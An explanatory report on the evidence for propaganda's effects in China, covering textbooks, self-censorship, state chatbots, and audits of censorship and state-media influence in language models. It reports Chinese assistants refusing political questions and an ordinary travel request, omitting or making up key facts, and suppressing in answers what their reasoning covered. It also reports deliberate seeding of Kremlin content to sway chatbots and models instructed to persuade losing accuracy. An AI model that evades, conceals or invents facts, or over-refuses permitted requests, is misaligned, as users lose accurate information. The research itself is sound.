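In an earlier summary on VoxEU, an economics website, the researchers put the shift in views of Chinese democracy at about 25 per cent of a standard deviation, compared with 10 per cent for having parents in the Communist Party. The later figure of 0.21 standard deviations combines two questions. On the question asking students to rate how democratic China is from 1 to 10, the new textbooks raised the average by 0.25 points, equivalent to one student in four moving up one point.

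The students rated China as more democratic and were more likely to say that ordinary people can't judge who would make a better village head. Both views are in the new books, which encourage citizens to take part in politics within limits that the Party sets. The students did not become keener on democracy in general.

Some of this change may come from students learning new facts. Students who used the new textbooks were more likely to know that China holds elections for village heads and People's Congress representatives. A student who learns that village elections exist has a reason to rate China as more democratic, even if the textbook leaves out how little those elections decide. The study can't separate the effect of the new facts from the effect of the arguments around them.

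Cantoni and colleagues also report persuasion rates, the share of people who adopted a view among those who would not otherwise have held it. The median across all questions was 8 per cent, and more than a quarter of the questions had rates above 20 per cent. For comparison, they cite estimates of 3 to 8 per cent for the effect of Fox News on American voters. A persuasion rate can be high even when few students change their views, because the denominator can be small. If only 20 students in 100 would otherwise have distrusted the central government, persuading 8 of them gives a rate of 40 per cent, although only 8 per cent of all the students changed their view.

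The evidence on behaviour is mixed. Students who used the new textbooks were 5.5 percentage points less likely to have ever bought stocks, a large difference given that only about one student in ten had. But they were no more likely to vote or join political groups, possibly because they had few chances to. They were also no more likely to have worked with classmates from ethnic minorities.

To estimate the effect on protest, Cantoni and colleagues used the Asian Barometer, a survey of the general population. Among educated Chinese respondents, those with more trust in local officials were less likely to have attended a demonstration. The researchers calculate that if the same relationship held for students, the new textbooks would make them 15 to 20 per cent less likely to protest or refuse taxes. This is a projection from a correlation, and people who trust their local officials may simply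 have better officials and less to protest about.

Several checks weaken particular results, so the overall pattern is more secure than any single estimate. Allowing each province its own trend across year groups reduced the effect on seeing China as democratic to 0.12 SD, which chance could explain, while the effect on trust in officials stayed at 0.22 SD. A stricter test, which treats each province as a single unit when accounting for chance, weakened the trust result instead. Its p-value rose from 0.006 to 0.062, while the democracy result remained significant at the 5 per cent level.

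Regressions of this type can also give wrong estimates when a treatment has different effects on different groups, partly because they compare places that switch later with places that have already switched. *What To Do (and Not to Do) with Causal Panel Analysis* (Chiu, Lan and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem as a live dispute in political science. In the textbook study, the effect looked similar for the first year group to use the new books and for later ones, so the distortion is probably modest.

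The response rate was also low, so the students who answered may not have been typical. In 2014 the researchers sent undergraduates around the dormitories with a paper version of the survey, and 347 of the 446 students approached completed it. The results for governance and markets were much the same, but those for political activity and the judgement of ordinary people were quite different.

### Did students learn what to think or what to say?

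Students who have spent three years memorising the new textbook know what answers the government wants. They could have the same private opinions as students who used the old textbook and merely give safer answers.

Preference falsification could explain the findings only if the new textbooks made students more cautious than the old ones did, or taught them a different safe answer. If every student added half a point of praise to her true opinion, the half point would cancel when the researchers subtracted one group's average from the other's.

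Cantoni and colleagues took some precautions against this. They used opinion questions from existing social surveys, which did not look like exam questions, and avoided taboo subjects such as multi-party elections. Students answered privately online. Many were willing to be critical: 65 per cent rated their trust in local government at 3 or below on a scale from 1 to 5, and more students gave the police a 2 than a 5. The effect was not significantly different among more risk-averse students, who should be the most careful. The main pattern also did not depend on exam pressure, since science students, for whom the politics paper counted for much less, gave similar answers on most subjects.

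The most common answer about local government was 3 under both sets of books, but the share of students who chose 4 rose by nearly 12 percentage points. The researchers read this as a change of opinion because students did not simply converge on one correct answer. This is weak evidence, since a student who had grown more careful might also move from 3 to 4.

The results on identity are more convincing evidence that students weren't just reciting. The Chinese term for the Chinese nation appears once in the old books and 100 times in the new ones, and "homeland" goes from 1 mention to 51. Every student must have known which answer on national identity the government preferred. If students had been reciting, their answers on identity should have changed at least as much as their answers on bribery, but their answers on identity hardly changed. The lack of an effect on environmental attitudes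 is less informative, because the new books said little about the environment.

Investment is the other useful case. It is still self-reported, but students had no political reason to hide having bought shares. The result supports a real change in attitudes to markets, but it doesn't show that the answers about officials were sincere.

The students probably did change some of their opinions, then, but the size of the private change is uncertain.

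### How much people in China hold back

The simplest way researchers look for hidden opinions is to vary how safe respondents feel, for example by telling some of them that the Party is connected with the survey. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) notes that Chinese respondents in recent experiments did not give more politically correct answers when told this. The article instead compares how often people answer "don't know" to questions about the regime and to harmless political questions. If they do so far more often for the regime questions, some of them are probably avoiding an honest answer. This method cannot detect people who lie instead of choosing "don't know".

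List experiments, in which respondents report only how many statements they agree with, have differed widely from one another in China in how far their estimates fall below direct answers. Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, surveyed 1,602 internet users in 2018. Asked directly, 90.4 per cent said they trusted the central government, but the list estimate was 76.7 per cent. The gap was about 5 points for trust in local government and 22.6 points for support for the removal of the presidential term limit, which had happened weeks earlier. The list estimate of support for the removal was below half. Nicholson and Huang also review earlier list experiments, which found gaps of 4, 25 and 28 points in trust or confidence.

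Another team surveyed about 2,000 people in June 2020 and again in November. Support for Xi Jinping was around 95 per cent when they asked directly and between 65 and 70 per cent by the list method. Only 8 per cent of those unwilling to protest gave fear as their reason, but the list method indicated that fear would keep nearly 40 per cent of respondents from protesting.

The surveys differ in date, wording and sample, so nobody can say which one measured the gap correctly. Part of the gap may come from politeness rather than fear of punishment. Nicholson and Huang found that people who habitually adjust their behaviour to impress others overstated their trust in the central government more than other people did.

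These figures describe how much people overstate their support at one moment. Interpreting the textbook result requires knowing whether that overstatement differs between two year groups, and Cantoni and colleagues report no list experiment that would measure this. Such an experiment might have been too noisy to help. Suppose researchers split 2,000 students into four groups of 500, by old or new book and by short or long list, and the number of statements each student agrees with has a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error on the difference between the books would be about 7 percentage points before any adjustment for province or year, so a real shift of 8 points could easily go undetected.

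Measuring behaviour avoids relying on survey answers. In September 2023, China's legislature was taking public comments on a draft law that would punish clothing or speech "harming national sentiments". In *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, Fisman, Li and Miao (2025) showed some of about 2,100 participants one-minute videos that were circulating at the time. They offered to pass on participants' comments anonymously to the government's website. In the control group, 11.4 per cent submitted criticism of the law. A video supporting the law lowered that share by 4.8 percentage points, and a critical video raised it by 6.6.

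Commenting to the government is a real action, but unlike holding a belief, it is public. Fisman and colleagues suspect that the videos worked largely by changing how viewers expected other people to judge critics of the law. In a follow-up with about 500 people, they told participants how earlier respondents had judged such critics. With this information, the emotional and calm versions of the supportive video no longer differed in effect. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the follow-up was much smaller and lacked a group that saw no video.

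Fear also remains a possible cause. A separate list experiment estimated that 16 per cent of people expected the government to punish dissenting comments. This estimate was not statistically different from zero, but with a sample of 312, that result can't rule out fear. In his discussion of *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, Morck (2026) raises self-censorship as an explanation for the low number of comments. He suggests repeating the list experiment separately for people who saw each type of video, to show whether the videos changed the fear of punishment.

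### What soft propaganda changes

The textbooks changed students' views of the government but had little effect on national feeling, whereas short patriotic videos have done the opposite. In *How Soft Propaganda Persuades*, Mattingly and Yao (2022) showed more than 6,800 people in China real clips from television dramas, state-backed social media accounts and newscasts, mostly about foreign violations of Chinese sovereignty. The clips made viewers angrier and more hostile to foreigners, and the hostility was still detectable five to seven days later. Viewers were also more willing to sign a petition calling on Japan to apologise for its conduct in the Second World War.

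The same clips had no effect on how viewers rated the government's performance or on their stated willingness to protest. Huang's crude messages had lowered both. A drama about a foreign invasion gives viewers a reason to be angry with the invader, but no information about whether today's officials take bribes. The textbook covers institutions in much more detail and is presumably much less likely to make anyone angry.

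Signing a petition against Japan carries little political risk in China, so this behavioural result is good evidence that the anger was real. It is a less useful test of whether propaganda can make people act on an opinion when doing so might harm them.

News can also change opinions on policy. Pan, Shao and Xu (2020), in *The Effects of Television News Propaganda*, made videos that closely resembled Chinese state news and found that viewers adopted the videos' policy positions for up to 48 hours. The effect did not vary with viewers' earlier leanings. But the experiment had 830 respondents, according to Wu, who later replicated the analysis. A sample of that size can detect only fairly large differences between types of viewer.

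All of these experiments gave people the material, but outside an experiment people have to choose it. In *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda*, Zhang and Liu analysed seven million posts by 96 state media accounts from 2009 to 2023 and ran two large randomised experiments. Soft propaganda, which mixes politics with entertainment, had increased sharply, but it did not attract more engagement, teach people more about politics or make them fonder of the government. It also put off people who wanted serious news. High-school students, by contrast, have to keep using their politics textbook even if they find it silly.

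### Audiences that already agree

Many people in Russia keep watching state media although they know it is biased. In the JOP Blog's *Propaganda That Sells*, Anton Shirikov attributes this to trust, which state media earn by telling government supporters what they already believe and like to hear. The government can then draw on that trust when it needs to explain bad news.

Shirikov tested part of this with more than 22,000 Russians, in an experiment presented as a quiz on spotting fake news. He showed participants news stories and randomly changed the outlet named as the source. Supporters of Vladimir Putin believed stories, even false ones, more often when a state outlet's name was attached. But state outlets lost this advantage when the stories criticised the government. Most respondents agreed that state media were not independent, and most still thought the news was accurate.

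The false stories matter most for the question of belief. Supporters accepted new claims because of the label, so affirming what an audience thinks can also lead it to accept claims it didn't already believe. But the experiment did not follow anyone over time, so it is unclear whether years of affirmation built the trust or whether supporters would have trusted any outlet on their side.

If affirmation were the whole story, propaganda should fail with critics. *The consequences of political persuasion in Greater China*, a dissertation based on experiments, surveys and interviews, comes close to that conclusion. Chinese persuasion worked better on people who already leaned towards the regime or whose families had benefited from state patronage, and it often had little effect on others or backfired. Yet Cantoni and colleagues found an effect at a university known for its critical students,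 and it was no larger among the children of Party members or smaller among those who followed foreign media. (With so few provinces switching during the period, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.)

Two papers at the April 2026 conference of the Midwest Political Science Association (MPSA) pooled experiments to try to settle such disagreements. *Authoritarian Propaganda is Effective Across Political Contexts and Audiences* jointly re-analyzed experiments and found that propaganda improved ratings of the regime's performance and shifted policy views to a similar degree across a wide range of audiences and places. The other paper statistically combines the results of 36 studies of Chinese propaganda and is, according to its abstract, the first meta-analysis of authoritarian propaganda.

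Only abstracts of the two papers are public, and the overview of the re-analysis gives no effect sizes. If the re-analysis holds up, it is evidence against the view that propaganda persuades only people who already agree with it, and against treating the negative effects on attitudes that Huang found as typical. It would not settle whether respondents were sincere. Combining many surveys reduces random error, but if people in all of them praised the government out of caution, the average will still overstate their support.

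### Conditions that favoured belief change

The textbook readers were about 15 to 18 years old. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that views are easier to change at that age, and that views formed then are more likely to last. That is plausible, but no adults studied the new books, so the data can't show how much age mattered. Being young can't be enough on its own, because the university students in Huang's survey were only slightly older.

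Repetition has somewhat better support. Students spent three years on the course and then sat an exam on it, and the differences persisted after they left school. Six months after Fisman and colleagues showed participants a one-minute video, 82 per cent remembered little or nothing of it, and its effect had disappeared. The video and the course differ too much in length to show how much repetition is needed. Long repetition also makes later messages harder to study. *Framing Foreign Aid* found that new arguments for Chinese foreign aid had no average effect on a public that already supported it, probably because people had heard such arguments for years.

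The source also looked ordinary. Students knew that the state wrote their textbooks, much as Russian viewers know who runs state television, but schools normally hand out politics textbooks, and the passages on elections read like information. The poem praising Xi in Huang's experiment, by contrast, was easy to ridicule from the first line. Yang and Zhu add that people have more reason to scrutinise official messages during a crisis, and students usually learn about village elections in calmer times. No experiment has given students the same text with and without its textbook cover, so the importance of the source can only be inferred by comparing very different studies.

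Finally, most of the students had little other information to check the textbook against. Nearly four in five came from urban backgrounds, so few would have seen a village election themselves. In an experiment around an election in an authoritarian country, state propaganda on social media persuaded only people who got all their news offline. Among people who read news online and were unhappy with the government, the propaganda reduced support for the incumbent.

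Cantoni and colleagues point out that the students at Peking University could have looked for other accounts on the internet. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) reports a separate 18-month experiment that gave people in China access to the uncensored internet. Access alone did not lead participants to seek out politically sensitive information. Temporary encouragement did, and those participants kept reading it after the encouragement ended, with broad and substantial effects. Apparently, a textbook could go unchallenged just because students had no particular reason to look elsewhere.

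## What Chinese assistants say, and whether saying it shows strength

A student who wants to check her politics textbook today may well ask a chatbot. In China, the government regulates what chatbots may answer, and government bodies have also built their own.

### Chatbots for teaching the doctrine

In May 2024, China's internet regulator announced a chatbot that drew attention abroad because it contained the president's instructions on political, social and economic life, officially called Xi Jinping Thought. The China Cyberspace Research Institute, which works under the regulator, launched it. Zhuang described it in *China rolls out large language model AI based on Xi Jinping Thought* as a closed system, still in internal testing, that could answer questions, outline reports, summarise and translate.

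The Independent's *China's latest AI chatbot is trained on President Xi Jinping's political ideology* reports that the chatbot drew on seven databases. Six held mostly information technology material from the regulator, and only the seventh held Xi Jinping Thought. Its makers mainly wanted to demonstrate uses in cybersecurity and IT research. Users could choose which database it answered from, which suggests that it relied at least partly on retrieval. There seem to be no reports that it ever opened to the public.

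Reuters (2026) reported in June that Xinhuanet, a listed company owned by the state news agency Xinhua, planned to spend over 1.1 billion yuan (more than 150 million US dollars) on an AI agent for "learning, researching, and disseminating" Xi Jinping Thought. Xinhua (2026) announced the launch of the agent, called Xinhua Yudian ("Xinhua lexicon"), on 26 June. One of its seven functions is theory learning. The others include tracing sources, answering questions about the news and drafting articles.

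Much of this is office work. An official can use the app to check that a document quotes Xi correctly. Xinhua's *主动拥抱人工智能时代的积极尝试* (2026) reports that an institution can have it installed on its own machines alongside its internal papers, and puts the underlying collection at several hundred billion characters. In Xinhua's *新华走笔丨“典悟”新华* (2026), an essay from that November, a product manager describes sending the model's answers to veteran editors, who found that it confused two near-synonyms for a leader's inspection visit. He puts the number of users at several hundred thousand.

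Xinhua also hopes to persuade people. Its launch-day commentary, *新华典评丨打造AI时代的可信之“典”* (2026), expresses the hope that the Party's theory will enter people's minds and hearts. According to a note at the end, the app helped write the commentary.

Universities build smaller versions. A team at South-Central Minzu University took Qwen2-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and trained it further on laws, academic papers, web text, and about 13 million characters of textbooks, histories and Party theory on ethnic affairs. The team then trained it to follow instructions and added retrieval. The university offers the model as a source of material for its course on the "community of the Chinese nation".

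Researchers know much more about what Chinese assistants say than about how people respond to it, and nobody seems to have studied how any of these chatbots affects its users. Xinhua reports user numbers and compliments, but neither shows that anyone's opinion changed. Someone who opens the app to check a quotation may never ask it whether a policy is good.

### What the public assistants refuse and get wrong

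Commercial assistants presumably reach many more people than the official ones. By December 2025, over 700 generative AI products had completed the regulator's filing procedure, according to Xinhua's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China* (2025). A company has to pass a security assessment before releasing such a product, and the regulator's teams check how models answer politically sensitive questions.

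Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the questions from events that censors removed from social media, from Human Rights Watch reports and from Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government blocked. They generally asked each model each question 100 times, in separate conversations, and counted apologies and stock evasions as refusals.

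In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The five American models, versions of GPT and Llama, refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time. The Chinese models' answers were also generally shorter, even when Pan and Xu excluded refusals.

The difference in accuracy is less clear. Pan and Xu call an answer completely inaccurate if it fails to convey the key facts, for example if an answer about Gao Yu does not say that she is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, but the rate for the most accurate Chinese models was about 8 per cent, within the American range of 6 to 10 per cent. Some of the inaccurate answers disputed the question. Others left out the main point, such as an account of internet regulation that never mentioned the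 Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. Others were made up, such as one model's claim that Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace laureate who was imprisoned in China, was a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Pan and Xu treat such errors as a sign of censorship, though they acknowledge that a model may also make things up when it has seen little text on a subject.

Government pressure is the obvious explanation for the refusals, and Pan and Xu checked it against some alternatives. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but that gap was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models, which suggests that Chinese-language training text is not the main cause. The difference between Chinese and American models was also much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, whereas weaker technology or different customers should have made the Chinese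 models do badly on those too.

Timing is weak evidence for the same conclusion. ChatGLM refused least among the Chinese models and was the only one whose version predated the August 2023 rules. But it was also developed at a university, which might explain its openness equally well. Pan and Xu call their evidence observational. They wrote the questions in June 2023 and their newest models date from 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for the assistants people use now.

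DeepSeek's R1 model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so researchers can see what the answer omits. In February and March 2025, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics that the authorities had censored elsewhere (*Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, 2025). Only 12 topics, or 1.9 per cent, produced an error message or a blank. For another 72, about 11 per cent, the reasoning addressed the topic but the answer contained none of its key words. Neither happened with 20 comparison topics unrelated to China.

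The 1.9 per cent is far below the 36 per cent that Pan and Xu report for DeepSeek, probably because Qiu and colleagues did not count a polite apology as a hard refusal. They also had a second DeepSeek model write answers from R1's reasoning, then compared these with R1's own answers. R1's answers had fewer references to transparency, government accountability and civic mobilisation, which a reader who saw only those answers could not easily notice.

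Chinese assistants can also refuse ordinary requests. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

### State media in the training data

American models rarely refuse questions about China, but their answers may still lean towards its government. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced one possible cause in *State media control influences large language models*: governments that tightly control the press also produce a large share of the freely available text that models learn from.

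The researchers first searched the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training set derived from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for long sequences of words that also appeared in state-coordinated media. Their media collection held about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the official study app launched in 2019. More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent, which is about 41 times the number of documents in the set from Chinese Wikipedia.

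Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, between 3 and 24 per cent matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest came from elsewhere, so a developer could not remove the material just by blocking official sites.

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what text commercial models learned from, but a model that has seen a passage often enough can sometimes complete it. Waight and colleagues gave several GPT and Claude models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models supplied the rest for between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases. The rate for phrases typical of ordinary Chinese web text was no higher.

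To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers trained an open model, Llama 2 13b, on additional Chinese documents. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted articles in state-controlled media on the same subjects and dates, and a third on a random sample of other Chinese web pages. They then compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with the original model's. If the extra training made no difference, the new version's answer would be more favourable to the government half the time. The version trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave the more favourable answer in almost 80 per cent of comparisons.

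The other two collections also made the model more favourable, though less so. The original model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered no and described China's socialist system as a form of democracy.

The 80 per cent is the share of questions on which the answer became more favourable, and doesn't measure the size of the change. Llama 2 had also been trained on very little Chinese text, which probably made it easier to shift than a model trained on a lot of it. Waight and colleagues repeated the exercise with the newer Llama 3.1, but accept that they don't know how closely the exercise resembles commercial training.

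The evidence on commercial models comes from asking the same question in two languages. Nine research assistants read pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which was which, and picked the Chinese-language one as more favourable to China's government 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions that had nothing to do with China, they picked it about half the time. When another model judged the pairs, the gap was bigger for larger models, with the Chinese-language answer picked 84.0 per cent of the time for GPT-4o and 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5. Chinese-language answers were also more favourable on questions that real users had asked about Xi or the Party.

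People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, regardless of what the state does. The Llama experiment partly addresses this, since scripted news had a larger effect than other Chinese text, but it can't show how much of the gap in GPT-4o comes from scripted news.

The comparison across countries has a similar weakness. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of its language's speakers, and asked the models about each country's politics in that language and in English. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government. But countries with unfree media differ from the others in many ways, including how much independent writing exists in their languages. Waight and colleagues think their six studies together make media control the best explanation, but concede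 that none is decisive alone.

These findings are compatible with those of Pan and Xu, who found that language explained only a small part of the refusals. A developer can train a model to refuse or add a filter that blocks answers, while a favourable tone can come from the training text without anyone at the company intending it. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* also found signs of the influence of censorship in every model it tested, using a classifier that could distinguish sanitised from unsanitised Chinese text with 91 per cent accuracy.

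### Kremlin narratives turn out to be rarer

Waight and colleagues believe that China has so far influenced American models unintentionally. By contrast, the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites, has published millions of items that are "almost certainly intended" to shape chatbots' answers, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). DFRLab also found the network's content in Common Crawl.

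Early audits suggested that the tactic was working. In tests by the company NewsGuard, chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time, according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. ISD, which researches extremism and disinformation, asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine. Russian sources appeared in 9 of 60 results even in German and French, which had the lowest rates.

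Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, argue that such audits used too few questions and lacked a clear explanation of how the questions were chosen. They built an automated procedure that generates questions from samples of documented Russian propaganda and ordinary news. It then checks five prominent models' answers for arguments that match Kremlin narratives, accounts of events that give the Kremlin's view without corrective context, and citations of propaganda outlets. Matching arguments and citations of propaganda outlets were substantially rarer than the earlier work suggests, and the risks were lowest for questions that resembled an ordinary search for information about Ukraine.

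The choice of questions probably explains much of the disagreement. Few reliable pages cover any one false story, so a model asked about it has little besides the story itself to draw on. When someone asks more generally how the war is going, the answer is based on thousands of news reports. An audit that starts from false stories can show what a model might repeat in the worst case, but it exaggerates how often people encounter such answers.

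This doesn't refute Waight and colleagues. The war in Ukraine has had heavy independent coverage in many languages, whereas much of the available Chinese text about the Party's leaders is in the state's own wording. Counting recognisable propaganda claims can also miss a general lean. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (2026) examined answers about the same war for features such as framing and the choice of place names. It found stable leanings that differed between models and that standard tests of factual accuracy did not detect.

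### What a user could learn about the sponsor's power

Nobody seems to have tested signalling theory on a chatbot, so applying it to these audits means extrapolating from research on news items, pictures and compulsory courses.

Users can see when an assistant recites slogans or refuses to answer, so they could learn something about its sponsor. Pan and Xu found that certain questions made Ernie Bot suggest a change of topic, after which the earlier conversation vanished from the user's history. A user who sees this can infer that the government can make a large company interrupt its own customers. If the assistant had instead given a smooth answer that left out the main fact, the user would have learned nothing about anyone's power, but might well have believed the answer.

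The same answer can also affect two people differently. Pan and Xu point out that politically informed users often ask sensitive questions to test the system, and learn little from the reply. Less informed users ask because they want to know. An evasive answer about a dissident would then come across to informed users as a show of power, but it would leave less informed users without the facts, and they are the people it is most likely to mislead.

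Absurd claims can strengthen the signal from a state news bulletin, but they should strengthen the signal from a chatbot less. Chatbots make ridiculous mistakes on many subjects, so a user who reads that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese weapons scientist may conclude only that the software is bad.

A bigger obstacle is that conversations are private. A refusal that one user sees can become shared knowledge if she posts a screenshot and others recognise it from their own conversations, but the censors can delete the screenshot.

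Compulsory use would change this. If a university required all its students to take a course with a doctrine-tuned assistant, each student would know that the others had to take it too, and the requirement would show the university's power even if they all found the answers ridiculous. Chinese institutions already require the study of official doctrine in other ways. In May 2025, Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) sent its Party branches a list of required study for all staff and students, most of it Xi's recent speeches, articles and official visits. There seem to be no reports of a university or ministry requiring the use of either the regulator's chatbot or Xinhua's.

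Fear of monitoring might have a similar effect. Pan and Xu mention that users who repeatedly ask blocked questions can have their accounts suspended, which suggests that a person or system keeps count. A user who suspects this may stop asking. If she assumes that others suspect it too, she will find it harder to tell from their silence whether they share her doubts.

### Why cheap text is a weak signal

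The earlier model of signalling, in which a strong government pays less for each unit of propaganda than a weak one does, shows what happens when text costs almost nothing. The benefit B of deterring a protest stays at 10. Let a unit of doctrinal text now cost a strong government 0.01 and a weak one 0.02. The weak government's cost is only double the strong one's, because both can adapt the same open model and neither has to threaten an editor. An amount m separates the two governments when

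0.01·m ≤ 10 ≤ 0.02·m

so m has to lie between 500 and 1,000. The table compares this with the earlier example.

| | Costly propaganda | Cheap text |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per unit to a strong government | 1 | 0.01 |
| Cost per unit to a weak government | 4 | 0.02 |
| Amounts that separate the two | 2.5 to 10 | 500 to 1,000 |
| Least that a strong government must spend to prove its strength | 2.5 | 5 |

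At the old amount of 5 units, a weak government would now pay only 0.10 to gain 10, so it would certainly copy a strong one, and citizens would learn nothing. A strong government now has to produce at least 500 units before a weak one stops copying it.

In principle, the strong government could do so. It must spend at least B·c_S/c_W, which depends on the ratio of the two costs, not their level. If the price of text had fallen a hundredfold for both governments and the ratio had stayed at four to one, the strong government would still have to spend only 2.5, though on 250 units instead of 2.5. The minimum rises to 5 in the example because the ratio has narrowed to two to one.

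The low price of doctrinal answers matters in practice because they can show a government's strength only if people notice how many there are. Suppose a user sees at most 50 in a month. A weak government could supply all 50 at a cost of 1, so they don't show her that the government is strong. The other 450 or more needed to show strength would have to appear in other people's conversations, which she can't see. Television doesn't have this problem, because a channel has only 24 hours in a day and everyone can see what it broadcasts.

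Making hundreds of companies install filters that annoy their customers takes inspectors and credible threats, even when text is easy to generate. A weak government would find that much harder than generating slogans. Refusals may therefore be a better signal of strength than reciting doctrine, provided users realise that the refusals are not one company's choice. Users can check this in a few minutes by asking several assistants the same question. But refusals are weaker evidence of strength if companies censor themselves out of caution, since they may do so even for a government that could not really punish them.

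Xinhuanet's 1.1 billion yuan is also a large sum, and the company disclosed it in public filings. But few citizens read those filings, and an app that helps officials with their paperwork has an obvious use apart from displaying power.

The app may even make officials' documents weaker evidence of effort and obedience. Officials previously had to learn the president's phrases and write them correctly. Once the app supplies and checks the phrases, a careless official can produce the same document as a devoted one.

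### An experiment that would separate the two

An experiment could distinguish belief change from signalling by varying what the assistant tells people separately from what they know about the power behind it. Participants would discuss a real policy with one of three assistants, all based on the same model:

- a neutral one, which gives the main facts and arguments on each side;
- a quietly slanted one, which is polite and accurate but leaves out facts that embarrass the government;
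- an openly doctrinal one, which recites official phrases and refuses critical questions.

Half the participants in each group would also read a short, true statement that the government requires every public assistant in the country to follow the same rules. The statement would include the number of products that have registered.

After the conversation, the researchers would measure private belief with a list experiment and with factual questions, such as how many people died in a flood, that carry a prize for accuracy. To measure perceived strength, they could ask how many of ten named assistants would refuse a particular question, again with a prize, since the correct answer is easy to check. They would also ask, more broadly, whether the government could enforce an unpopular order. Participants would then estimate how many others support the policy and, finally, have a chance to send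 the government an anonymous criticism of the policy.

The explanations predict different results:

| Comparison | If the assistant changes beliefs | If it signals strength |
|---|---|---|
| Quietly slanted against neutral | Private belief moves towards the government | No change in perceived strength |
| Openly doctrinal against neutral | Belief moves only if the recited reasons convince | Perceived strength rises and criticism falls, though belief stays put or worsens |
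| Adding the statement about the rules | Little further change in belief | Perceived strength rises more after the doctrinal assistant than after the neutral one |

The last comparison matters most for signalling. Reading that the government controls every assistant could make the government look stronger whatever the participant had just seen, so an increase in all three groups would show only that the statement was informative. A larger increase after the doctrinal assistant would mean that the recitation itself had added to the government's perceived strength.

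Two further steps would test the remaining explanations. A week later, the researchers would give half the participants the facts that the slanted assistant had omitted. If their beliefs returned to the level of the neutral group, that would mean the omission had caused the change. To test whether fear of monitoring affected the answers, the researchers could delete every transcript but tell only a random half of the participants about this beforehand. If the doctrinal assistant reduced criticism mostly among people who had not been told, fear of being identified would be the more likely reason.

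Such a study would have to be large. Researchers would need about 1,570 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between them at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The most important comparison for signalling is a difference between two differences, which is noisier, so detecting 0.1 SD would take about 3,140 people in each of four groups, or roughly 12,600 in total. The list experiment would need even more.

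It would also be difficult to run in China, where inviting participants to criticise a policy could put them at risk. Chinese speakers living abroad would be safer to recruit, but most of them have less to fear from the government, so a doctrinal assistant that failed to deter them might still deter people in Beijing.

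## Survey experiments with models told to persuade

Since about 2024, researchers have often run a simpler experiment, mostly in Britain and the United States, in which they instruct a language model to argue for one side of an issue and test whether the people who talk to it change their opinions. None of these models recites official doctrine, but the experiments show how much a chatbot's arguments can change people's opinions and why some chatbots are more persuasive than others.

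### Measuring a change of opinion

Participants rate their agreement with a statement, usually from 0 to 100. They are then randomly assigned to a conversation with the persuading model or to a control group, and afterwards they rate the same statement again. The effect is the difference between the groups' average final ratings.

The effect a persuasion experiment measures depends on its control group. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes an experiment from July 2024, about a week after a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. Half the participants discussed conspiracy theories about the shooting with a model that argued against them. A quarter read fixed information, and a quarter debated with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions. Comparing the first group with the cat-and-dog group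 removes any effect of chatting with an AI, and comparing it with the group that read fixed information shows whether conversation adds anything.

The initial rating makes the estimates much more precise, because people's second answers mostly resemble their first. If the two answers have a correlation of r, adjusting for the first removes a share r² of the variance. When r is 0.8, this removes 64 per cent of the variance, so detecting a difference of 0.1 SD takes only about 565 people in each group instead of 1,570. But participants can also see which opinion the researchers are measuring. Some may change their answer to please the researchers, and others may repeat it to look consistent.

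Studies usually report results in percentage points, which can mean two things. On a 0–100 scale, an effect of 10 points means the average rating rose by 10, perhaps because everyone moved by 10 or because one person in five moved by 50. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as signing a petition, it means 10 more people in every 100 signed.

### Size, personal data, instructions and training

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used this design in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant talked with one of 19 models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. Conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes, although participants could collect their fee after two exchanges.

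A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 2.9 points more. The researchers then varied the model, its instructions and its training. In the table, a dash marks a comparison that has no single accuracy figure.

| What changed | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 | Higher, where later training was the same |
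| Personal information about the user | +0.4 | — |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 for one version of GPT-4o |
| Further training on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Choosing among draft replies, open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Choosing among draft replies, commercial models | +0.6 | — |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

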